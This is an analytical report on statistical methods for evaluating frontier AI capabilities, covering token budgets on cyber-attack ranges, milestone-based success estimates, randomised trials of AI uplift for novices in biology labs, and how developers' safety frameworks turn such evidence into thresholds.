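Weighting steps by human time makes the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos larger. If the first 22 steps are equally long and none of the unfinished Mythos runs got beyond them, then under the 14-hour estimate Mythos completed an average of 7.6 hours of human work per run and Opus 4.6 completed 4.4. That is a ratio of 1.7, compared with 1.4 when all steps count equally. If the extra six hours in the later estimate all belong to the last ten steps, the ratio is 2.2. Mythos ranks higher in each case, but a claim that one model gets "38% further" than another depends on the weights.

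AISI's chart also marks nine larger milestones in the attack, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Evaluators could count those instead, though none of these scales is obviously right.

### The budget as a censoring limit

A run that is still going after 100 million tokens is right-censored. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a June 2026 paper by AISI researchers, handles this by drawing a curve over all budgets up to the limit. For each run i, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) record the final score sᵢ and the number of tokens κᵢ at which the run first reached it. The run's score at budget t is

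Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

The curve shows the average score over runs. When scores are pass or fail, it equals one minus the survival curve. For The Last Ones, it shows the average share of the 32 steps completed. If the curve is still rising at the token limit, the final score is a lower bound on what the model could do with more tokens.

Agents solve a meaningful share of tasks only after using many tokens. AISI and the security company Irregular tested this on *capture-the-flag* tasks, self-contained hacking exercises in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents first solved about 8% of AISI's tasks when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so further gains require more and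 more tokens. An increase that takes 5 million extra tokens at the low end of the budget range takes 25 million at the high end.

More tokens don't help an agent that has no new answers to try. In McFadyen and colleagues' main experiments, a separate language model stopped a run after three equivalent answers in a row. When agents got no feedback on their answers, this rule ended 92% to 100% of runs on benchmarks of mathematics, software engineering and medicine, and only 0% to 8% used up their budget. If analysts treated the stopped runs as censored, the censoring would be informative, because whether a run was stopped depended on how it was going.

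The researchers also looked for plateaus, but whether a curve counts as flat depends heavily on the size of the test. They call a curve flat if, between half the token limit and the full limit, it rises by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On The Last Ones, with five runs of 32 steps, one extra step in one run amounts to a rise of 2.1 points per tenfold increase. A flat curve there means that none of the five runs completed another step between 50 million and 100 million tokens. On the 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts each, two late successes in 355 attempts are enough for a curve to count as still rising.

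By this criterion, the curves for Sonnet 4.5 and the newer Mythos checkpoint were flat on The Last Ones. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5's curve was flat because the model had probably reached the limit of its ability, and Mythos's because it had already completed most of the steps. AISI had reported that the first Mythos checkpoint was still improving at 100 million tokens. With so few runs, chance could account for part of the difference between the two checkpoints.

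### Tokens and human time

If long tasks need more tokens, a common limit will cut them off first. In 2026, The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reported that the tokens an agent needs rise with human time as a *power law*. The original source is AISI's *More compute, more capability*. AISI took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks, and plotted the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve each one against the human time. The relationship was

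tokens needed = c × (human time)ᵃ,

with a between about 0.7 and 1.0. Doubling the human time therefore multiplies the tokens needed by between 1.6 and 2.

AISI has not yet published the detailed paper, and its examples don't fit the exponent. It says a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. A 40-hour week has 2,400 minutes, so even with an exponent of 1, a week of work should need only 2,400 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, or about 12 million if the one-minute task takes 5,000. The examples may be based on typical runs and the exponent on those that used the fewest tokens, but until the paper appears, evaluators shouldn't use either to set budgets for very long tasks.

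The choice of data could bias the exponent in either direction. Tasks that need more tokens than the limit allows have no successful run, so they are missing from the plot. Most of them are probably long, and leaving them out makes tokens appear to rise more slowly with human time. But agents solve short tasks more often, so the lowest token count for a short task is picked from more successful runs and is likely to be unusually low, which makes the rise look steeper.

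The number of tokens needed per human hour also varies widely across AISI's own tests. The first model to finish The Last Ones needed at least 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per human hour if the range takes a person 20 hours. But Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest capture-the-flag tasks on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Those tasks take people at least eight hours, so the model used no more than about 310,000 tokens per human hour. AISI says the minimum may change as models improve.

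Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why agents now use more tokens. They do larger jobs, for which a person would also charge more, and they may cost more relative to a person doing the same job. The power law concerns the first reason. With an exponent of 1, the number of tokens an agent uses for each hour the task would take a person stays the same as tasks get longer, and with an exponent of 0.7 it falls. If hourly pay and token prices stay the same, neither exponent would make long tasks more expensive relative to human labour.

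### How a common budget changes comparisons

The token limit affects a test's result even when it is the same for every model. AISI estimates time horizons on capture-the-flag tasks with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens, because it found that without the limit, the newest models succeeded too often for it to calculate their horizons. The limit makes the tasks hard enough to distinguish models, but it also means that the result partly measures how efficiently a model uses tokens.

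In AISI's later analysis, one recent model's 80% time horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the strongest models, the horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14. The estimate for the strongest models is less reliable because the longest task in AISI's test set in May 2026 took 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. AISI used a penalised logistic fit, which can produce a finite horizon even when a model passes nearly every task, but the result then depends on the penalty.

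A token budget 20 times as large made horizons six to seven times as long, so the horizon grew roughly as B^0.6, where B is the budget. If the token limit were the only obstacle and the power law held, a 20-fold budget would lengthen the horizon at least 20-fold. Agents must therefore also fail for reasons that extra tokens don't fix.

Newer models gained more from large budgets than older models did, so the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one, so forecasts based on the same models and tasks can differ depending on the budget.

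McFadyen and colleagues tried to find out where the gains of newer models come from. In the capture-the-flag tests, newer models solved more tasks, solved them more consistently, and used fewer tokens. The first two gains are hard to separate with five runs per task. The researchers count a model as able to solve a task if it succeeds in at least two runs. A model with a 30% chance of success per run would meet that criterion only 47% of the time, so a more consistent model also appears able to solve more tasks.

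Giving models the same token limit can also reverse their ranking. Suppose model F succeeds in 60% of attempts and model G in 90% when both have enough tokens. F needs 0.5 million tokens for each hour the task would take a human, while G needs 2 million.

| Task and limit | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour task, 2.5 million tokens | 60% | 90% |
| Four-hour task, 2.5 million tokens | 60% | 0% |
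| Four-hour task, 50 million tokens | 60% | 90% |

G needs 8 million tokens for four-hour tasks, so it looks incapable of them under the small limit. With a larger budget, it succeeds 90% of the time, which someone deciding whether G is dangerous would want to know.

Real reversals may be less common than this example suggests. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that models trained with more computing power scored higher at every budget, although their advantage varied between tasks. But AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of individual tasks, so the choice of tasks could still change the ranking of two models with similar scores.

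McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at the same budgets over a wide range. In a July note on measuring ability, METR (2026) treats the score as a function of spending, which can mean money or time as well as tokens. Comparing agents with people requires a common unit such as dollars. Models can rank differently at equal dollar budgets than at equal token budgets if one costs much more per token.

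Irregular proposes combining budget and pass rate into a single number, the *cost per success*, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It usually falls at first as the budget grows, because few attempts succeed on a very small budget. It rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have no real chance of succeeding. On The Last Ones, ten attempts could use at most a billion tokens in total, so the first Mythos checkpoint averaged at most 333 million tokens per completion and the newer one at most 167 million. These figures are as uncertain as the pass rates used to calculate them.

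### Milestone estimates from 2024

Two years earlier, models hardly ever finished hard agent tasks, so evaluators tried to calculate small success probabilities from partial progress. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced two methods in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). The *milestone method* divides a task into stages and starts the agent at the beginning of each, as though it had already completed the earlier ones. The chance of completing the whole task is then the product of the chances of passing each stage:

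P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁).

If an agent passes each of four milestones 20% of the time, multiplying the four rates gives a 0.16% chance of passing them all. Evaluators would need 625 full attempts on average to see one complete success, but only about five attempts at each milestone to see it passed once.

For tasks that an agent could not solve even this way, Phuong and colleagues used a method called *expert best-of-N*. The model proposes several next actions, ordered from most to least probable, and a human expert picks the first one that looks useful. If the expert picks number i, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/[i(i + 1)], which is 1/2 for the first proposal, 1/6 for the second, and 1/12 for the third.

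*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on ten tasks, mostly from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. GPT-4o attempted most of the tasks, and GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted the easier ones. The researchers ran 100 full attempts at each task and 100 attempts at each milestone, then compared the methods' estimates with the actual success rates.

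When success required the correct answer at every milestone in the correct order, the actual success rate fell outside the milestone method's 97.5% interval on only one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer mattered, it fell outside on seven, and the method consistently underestimated the rate. Agents had reached the right answer by skipping or reordering milestones, even though Højmark and colleagues had chosen tasks that suited the method, with each stage depending on the last.

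They also proved that a milestone estimate almost always varies less across repeated tests than a pass rate based on the same number of full attempts. The milestone estimate can still be consistently wrong, and for a dangerous capability, an estimate that is too low is worse than one that is too high.

The expert method did worse. Its estimates were too low on every task and had little relation to the actual success rates. The formula makes low estimates almost inevitable. If a task takes ten steps and the model's first proposal is right every time, the estimate is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, even though the model would have succeeded without help.

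### From ten failures to a bound

One DeepMind result shows how much a reassuring estimate can depend on its assumptions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a task with four milestones on which Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten attempts at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues had reported an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the task, using a Bayesian calculation that started by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely at each milestone.

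With the same starting assumption about the overall success rate, forty failed attempts at the full task would give an upper bound of about 8.6%, more than 200 times higher. The difference comes from assuming that an agent has to pass all four milestones and that its chances at each are independent. Dividing the task more finely would also make the agent look less capable before any test, because the starting assumption implies an average success rate of 1 in 16 with four milestones and 1 in 256 with eight.

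Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues instead calculated how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, counting each try at a single milestone as one attempt. They used the same 40 failures and a confidence level of 97.5%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, their formula guarantees that the chance stays below 1% for 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends this to 185. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the guarantee covers only 10 attempts.

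An agent that starts over on each attempt has to pass all four milestones in a row. If p is its chance of passing each one and B is the number of attempts, its chance of finishing is approximately Bp⁴ when p is very small. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes across all its attempts, so its chance is approximately (Bp)⁴/24, which grows with the fourth power of the number of attempts. An intruder who keeps the access already gained is closer to this second case.

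These guarantees still assume no other route to the goal, and that an agent starting from a prepared milestone does at least as well as one that reached the milestone on its own. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues did not test either assumption, and Højmark and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt the first.

Evaluators now have less need for such calculations on The Last Ones, because some models finish it. AISI lets agents attempt the whole range and counts the steps they complete, without multiplying stage probabilities. Højmark and colleagues suggested borrowing better methods from other sciences for estimating rare events. Their next project, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), instead compared six ways of predicting agents' benchmark scores, using information such as release date, computing power or results on other benchmarks.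 These methods can help evaluators anticipate a future model's score, but they don't estimate how often a current model would succeed at a task it has never completed.

AISI is working on ways to predict performance at high token budgets from runs with smaller budgets. It also wants to define a *minimum informative budget*, the point at which more tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks. On The Last Ones, no 10-million-token run has so far completed every step, so a forecast based on those runs would have to use the number of steps completed.

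## Randomised trials of people using AI

Evaluators can run an agent on the same task ten times within a few days, but people can't repeat a task this way because they learn from each attempt and may need weeks for laboratory work. Uplift trials therefore produce few results for their cost, and the amount of information each participant provides matters more.

### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest published trial of whether AI helps novices in a physical biology laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Each participant could use the laboratory for 39 four-hour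 sessions over eight weeks. Participants received goals but no instructions, worked alone, and could repeat a task as often as they liked.

Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence, which models how someone might build a virus from its genetic sequence. They were cell culture (keeping human cells alive over several generations), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up exercise in measuring small volumes of liquid and a later task in measuring RNA. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

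The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The group also received new models as they came out, including GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended, so the trial tested access to the best models of mid-2025 rather than to one fixed model.

### Results by measure

| Measure | AI group compared with internet group | Strength of evidence | Status of the analysis |
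|---|---|---|---|
| Passed all three core tasks | 5.2% against 6.6% | P = 0.759 | Primary |
| Passed cell culture | 68.8% against 55.3% | P = 0.059 | Secondary |
| Time to pass all core tasks (RMST) | 52.0 against 51.9 days | P = 0.88 | Exploratory, specified in advance |
| Time to pass cell culture (RMST) | 33.3 against 39.3 days | P = 0.02 | Exploratory, specified in advance |
| Reached one registered milestone per task | Higher on 3 of 4 tasks | P from 0.08 to 0.61 | Partial outcome, registered in advance |
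| Reached each step | More people at 21 of 22 steps | No test | Not among the listed pre-specified analyses |
| Furthest step reached (ordinal models) | Further on all 4 tasks | 81% to 96% probability of a benefit | Not among the listed pre-specified analyses |
| Success on a typical task (pooled model) | Risk ratio 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 | Post hoc |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core sequence. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that results on the remaining tasks were also close. The AI group did better at virus production (18% versus 12%), measuring RNA (10% versus 7%) and the warm-up (82% versus 78%), but slightly worse at molecular cloning (16% versus 18%).

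The strongest results for AI come from analyses that were exploratory or that the researchers chose later. The researchers also didn't correct for testing several secondary outcomes, because they considered each task a separate skill. A simple correction for the five planned time comparisons would raise the P value of 0.02 to 0.10. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections can hide real risks, and recommend reporting both the raw and the corrected values. Read that way, the cell culture result justifies another trial but doesn't establish an effect.

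### Six days sooner at cell culture

The result for time looks much stronger than the result for pass rates, with a P value of 0.02 instead of 0.059. But the two values are not directly comparable, because 0.02 is two-sided and 0.059 is one-sided, from a test only for a benefit from AI. The table puts all the cell culture comparisons on the one-sided scale. The z-test and RMST values are calculated from the published results.

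| Comparison | One-sided P |
|---|---|
| Pass rates, all 153 participants, Fisher's exact test | 0.059 |
| Pass rates, all 153 participants, z-test | 0.042 |
| Pass rates, 128 participants who stayed, Fisher's exact test | 0.025 |
| Pass rates, 128 participants who stayed, z-test | 0.016 |
| Survival curves (log-rank test) | 0.012 |
| RMST | 0.010 |

The researchers had registered a z-test, but replaced it with the more conservative Fisher's exact test because successes on some tasks were so rare. They made the change before they knew who was in which group. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group passed the cell culture task.

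Most of the fall from 0.059 to about 0.01 therefore comes from using a less cautious test and leaving out the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, not from information about time. The main pass-fail analysis counts people who left before passing as failures. The time analysis censors them when they leave, which makes it more like the comparison of people who stayed. The small contribution from timing agrees with the calculation for time to success under a constant rate, where pass or fail keeps about 93% of the information at a pass rate of 62%.

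An analysis that censors participants when they leave estimates how quickly the groups would have succeeded if everyone had stayed. But frustrated participants may have been more likely to leave, which would make the censoring informative and bias the estimates. The bias would partly cancel between the groups if people left both for similar reasons. Similar numbers left, 13 in the AI group and 12 in the internet group, but their reasons may have differed.

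The six-day difference in RMST partly reflects the AI group's higher pass rate. RMST includes people who never passed, so a group's average falls if more of its members pass, even if nobody passes sooner. If successful members of both groups had taken equally long on average, the higher pass rate alone would have produced a difference of about 3.4 days. Only the other two and a half days or so would reflect earlier success. Six calendar days contained about four laboratory sessions.

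Participants also worked on several tasks in parallel and chose how to divide their time, so someone could pass cell culture early by neglecting molecular cloning. Hong and colleagues therefore treat time to completion as a rough indicator of overall efficiency, not of speed on any one task.

Measuring time could add almost no information for the full core sequence, because about 94% of participants never completed it. The average times with and without AI are therefore both within about a day of the 53-day limit. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.3 days sooner with AI to 1.5 days later, and it is this narrow mostly because so few people succeeded.

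### Twenty-one of 22 steps

Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group reached each step. The count was higher in the AI group for every step except the last one in molecular cloning. If the steps were independent and AI made no difference, the AI group would have the higher count on at least 21 of the 22 steps in about one in 180,000 trials.

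However, the steps are nested. A person who completes the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so one able person adds to the count five times. Suppose a task has five steps, AI makes no difference, and people are equally likely to finish with any number of steps from zero to five. Ignoring ties, the AI group would then lead at all five steps in one trial out of six. If the steps were independent, it would do so in one trial out of 32. If all four tasks worked this way and were independent of each other, the AI group would lead on at least 21 steps about once in 350 trials.

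Even that figure exaggerates the evidence, because the same people did all four tasks. If the more able people happen to be in one group, that group will tend to lead on every task. The trial's groups were similar overall, but small differences are unavoidable. For example, a bachelor's degree was the highest qualification for 12 people in the AI group and three in the internet group.

The count also depends on how the researchers defined the steps. For virus production, they registered a milestone before the trial, which 13.0% of the AI group and 13.2% of the internet group reached. The later list of steps replaces this milestone with an easier one, on which the AI group did better. With the registered milestone, the count would have been 20 of 22. Replacing it might be justified, because more people in the AI group passed the whole task (18.2%) than reached this supposedly intermediate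 stage.

Seven of the 22 steps record only that a participant reported starting a task or requested materials, whether or not the materials were correct. AI may help most at this stage. In molecular cloning, the AI group first requested materials sooner, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or materials. A step score that counts any request would count the AI group's earlier requests as progress, although they brought participants no closer to a correct result.

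### Ordinal regression on steps

To avoid treating nested steps as separate results, Hong and colleagues gave each participant one score per task, the furthest step reached. They analysed the scores with *ordinal regression*, which uses the order of the steps but does not assume that they are equally far apart. If Y is the furthest step, and x is 1 for the AI group and 0 for the internet group, the model is

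ln[P(Y ≥ j) / P(Y < j)] = aⱼ + d x.

The numbers aⱼ describe how hard each step is to reach. The effect of AI is the odds ratio e^d. If it is 1.5, access to AI multiplies the odds of reaching any given step by 1.5. Evaluators don't have to choose weights for the steps, which removes one source of disagreement between analyses of the same data.

The estimated probability that AI helped ranged from 80.9% to 96.4%, depending on the task. With the weak starting assumptions that Hong and colleagues used, these correspond roughly to one-sided P values between 0.19 and 0.04. For cell culture, the pass rate alone gave a P value of 0.059, so the steps can't have added much. The largest change was in molecular cloning, where the internet group had a slightly higher pass rate but the ordinal model favoured AI.

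The molecular cloning results also show a weakness of the model, which assumes the same odds ratio at every step. The odds ratio calculated from the published pass rates is 1.29 in favour of AI at the registered milestone of one nearly correct result, and 0.82 at completion, in favour of the internet group. The numbers are small enough that chance could explain the difference. But if AI really helps people begin and doesn't help them finish, a single odds ratio averages the two effects and suggests a benefit at completion that doesn't exist.

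The step results suggest that AI helped people start tasks and get further, but none of the four estimates is conclusive, all four come from the same people, and some steps involve little skill. Hong and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that step measures reveal effects of AI that pass-fail measures miss. They argue that people who get further may be more likely to succeed eventually. A longer trial could test this by checking whether the AI group, which led at early steps, goes on to complete more tasks.

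### Pooling the tasks

The post hoc model combines the pass-fail results from all five tasks. It estimates a separate effect of AI for each task but pulls the estimates towards their average, and it gives each participant a skill level that affects all their results. For the core sequence, it estimates that people with AI are 1.32 times as likely to succeed as people without it (the risk ratio), whereas the observed ratio was 0.79.

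The sign changes because the model uses results from people who passed only some of the tasks. Multiplying the AI group's advantage at cell culture (1.25) and virus production (1.54) by its disadvantage at cloning (0.85) gives a ratio of 1.6. But if success on each task were independent of success on the others, only 2.0% of the AI group and 1.2% of the internet group would have completed all three. The actual figures were higher, at 5.2% and 6.6%, because the same people tended to pass several tasks. The model therefore has to include a skill level for each person.

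Three other versions of the model gave broadly similar pooled estimates, so the result is fairly stable across analyses, but it is still uncertain. The model's 95% interval for the core sequence is 0.69 to 2.35, compared with 0.24 to 2.62 based only on the nine people who completed the sequence. Pooling mainly ruled out the possibility that AI greatly reduces novices' chances. It lowered the upper limit only slightly, and the upper limit matters most when the concern is that AI helps too much.

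### How large an effect the trial could have missed

The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, respectively. Because so few participants succeeded, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 (a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3.

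A finding of no significant difference from such a trial has the same weakness as a toxicologist's no-observed-effect level, because the study may have been too small to detect a real effect. A trial would need roughly 440 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 from the same starting point. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase, and a test of whether the effect lies within limits set beforehand. By that standard, the trial is more informative than its P value suggests, because even the direct interval for the core sequence excludes a fivefold increase, though not a twofold one.

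The trial cost $1.9 million, according to a post for METR (2026) by Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors. He says that most of the costs are fixed, so testing another model on the same participants' tasks would be straightforward, and that skilled staff are harder to find than money. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. He proposes repeating such trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper benchmarks that developers run for each release. His example of a larger uplift is an increase of 15 percentage points. From the same baseline, that would be an odds ratio of nearly 4, which a trial of this size would probably detect.

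### The amount of AI use

Participants in the AI group used from almost no tokens to 1.4 million, so Hong and colleagues could check whether people who used AI more did better. A one-standard-deviation increase in use multiplied the odds of passing cell culture by 1.39, but the 95% interval runs from 0.71 to 2.73. They take this as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship.

The interval is too wide to support that conclusion, since it includes both a moderate reduction and nearly a threefold increase. Participants also chose how much to use the model. Someone whose cells keep dying may ask it more questions, which would hide any benefit. To measure a dose-response curve, researchers would have to randomly assign different amounts of access or training.

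Some people may have used the models badly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model might have recognised a problem in a photograph. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Righetti thinks the trial may underestimate what people could do with more practice or better tools, though he says it isn't yet known whether such trials underestimate or overestimate real-world effects.

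### A three-day laboratory study

A smaller experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory recorded results for each day of work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Each person had up to two attempts at the three-day procedure.

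| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed day one on the first attempt | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Completed all three days on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Completed all three days within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Confirmed protein in the final sample | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Counting completed days instead of full completions on the first attempt gives an average of 2.2 days with AI and 1.2 without. The one-sided P value falls from 0.26 to 0.18, a small improvement that doesn't make up for having only ten participants. One person in each group completed all three days without producing any detectable protein, so counting completed steps can overstate success even when every step has its own test.

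Experts also helped participants who were stuck, so that everyone would complete as much of the procedure as possible. This gave the researchers more to observe at the later stages, but the pass rates don't show what participants could have done alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that future studies divide the work into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. Every participant would then contribute a result for every segment, whereas in the Active Site trial a failure in cell culture prevented people from attempting virus production. However, as with milestone tests of agents, success on separate segments doesn't show that someone could carry out the whole sequence.

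They also prefer tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. Active Site, by contrast, found differences easier to detect on tasks where about half of the participants succeed. Which is better depends on whether one measures the effect in percentage points or as an odds ratio. For a 90% chance of detecting a rise of 15 percentage points, a trial needs about 50 people per group if nobody succeeds without AI, and about 180 if half do. For the same chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, it needs about 440 people per group at the Active Site baseline of 6.6%, but about 150 at a baseline of 50%.

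Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies, because people differ so much and the outcome is so hard to measure. They recommend keeping detailed records of errors and behaviour at each stage. Such records helped them discover that an earlier version of the AI assistant kept telling people to press a red button their equipment didn't have. But differences between people are a reason to use larger randomised groups, and a detailed description of five people can't show how often AI would help others.

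### Biology tasks on a computer

The effects were much larger when participants worked at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices questions and programming tasks from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", but that number is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, a ratio of about 3.4.

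On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory work, the average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, a large enough effect for all-or-nothing scoring to detect. Some questions required participants to select every correct statement, and for these Zhang and colleagues also counted how many selections a participant would have to add or remove to reach the right answer. Someone who selects two of three correct statements and no wrong ones gets zero for accuracy but is one change away from the answer. The AI group did better on this graded measure too, at every point the researchers checked.

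Participants recorded their best answer at regular intervals. On most benchmarks, scores in the AI group improved with time, while those in the internet group hardly changed, so a short test would have shown a smaller benefit from AI. The average score at each time describes these data better than a survival curve, because people can replace a right answer with a wrong one. On one long virology task, the AI group's score fell slightly.

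That task was also the only one of the eight benchmarks on which the AI group did not score higher (53.4% against the other group's 58.2%). Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because both groups were given the key scientific paper, so participants did not need AI to find it.

The evidence is weaker than the narrow interval suggests. Only the 47 participants with technical backgrounds, who did the programming and other long tasks, were randomly assigned to groups. The ten who answered the written and multiple-choice questions alternated between working with and without AI. Comparing each person's results with and without AI controls for differences in ability, but people may remember what they learned with AI when they next work without it.

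The study also tested AI models without people, the third condition that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. On several benchmarks, the models alone scored higher than the novices using them. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, the best model alone scored 60.5%, while novices with AI scored 42.2%. A model can answer such questions directly, but in a laboratory a person has to carry out its advice. This difference in tasks probably explains more of the gap between the two trials than the choice of measure does, though the trials also differed in participants and scoring.

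### Time taken and time to success

Uplift studies have recorded time since at least 2024, when Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI measured both accuracy and time taken in a study of written tasks about creating biological threats. Vaccaro and colleagues include that study among those with too few participants to detect important effects.

Time taken differs from time to success. If one person submits a wrong answer after 20 minutes and another submits the right one after an hour, the first has taken less time but has not succeeded sooner. To measure whether AI speeds up success, researchers should count the wrong answer as a permanent failure.

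The distinction between graded and pass-fail measures matters in *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a small cybersecurity pilot in which eight doctoral students repaired security flaws in software, with a limit of 20 minutes per repair. Repairs took 13.8 minutes on average with AI and 15.6 without it. Of the repairs made with AI, 50% worked properly and 50% passed the security tests, compared with 56% and 44% of those made without it. These percentages would fit 16 repairs in each condition, which would make each difference a single repair. The average times could favour AI even if it only helped people submit sooner, so the planned larger study will need to report both how long successful repairs took and how many repairs failed.

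## Choosing a measure for a safety threshold

Test results affect a developer's actions only when someone compares them with a threshold. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic state most of their thresholds in words, collect several kinds of numerical evidence, and use judgement to decide whether that evidence meets the threshold.

### Written criteria and the numbers behind them

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

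On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI says a model at this level can discover new vulnerabilities and work out how to attack them "across many well-protected systems" without a human directing every move. This criterion is close to pass-fail, but OpenAI doesn't give a number for "many". OpenAI had based an earlier warning about Astra on internal evaluations and expert assessments, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* calls its general approach a "holistic risk assessment process".

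Anthropic has a separate threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits their development. In footnotes, Anthropic indicates the scale it has in mind, such as a team with millions of dollars and harm comparable to COVID-19. These details describe the threat, but evaluators can't work out from them which test score would show that a model can replace a specialist. Anthropic admits that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will determine whether a model has reached the threshold.

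The evidence for this threshold is partly graded. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes tests of the model. Expert teams wrote reports with the model's help, and graders estimated that reproducing them without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the threshold, and thezvi agrees but wants to know what higher number would have changed the decision.

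Exercises like this take a lot of expert time, so evaluators can't repeat them often. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* discusses how these decisions depend on human-intensive evaluations.

The threshold for automated AI research comes closest to being numerical. One way to meet it is for AI progress to reach "double the rate of progress" Anthropic would otherwise expect, with automation plausibly causing a large part of the speedup. If better hardware and algorithms would normally amount to a ninefold increase in computing power each year, doubling the rate means an 81-fold increase each year.

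Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 had not reached this threshold because the model was "less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation". This argument requires only that the evaluations rank the two models consistently, but any mistake in the company's assessment of Mythos 5 carries over to Sonnet 5. The argument also doesn't work for a developer's strongest model. Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

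Developers also use uplift ratios. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic's 2025 tests, which had eight to ten participants per condition. Anthropic's 2026 policy does not specify a ratio for "significantly help".

AI companies' safety frameworks are often vague about acceptable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The scores are judgements about the written frameworks and don't measure what the companies do.

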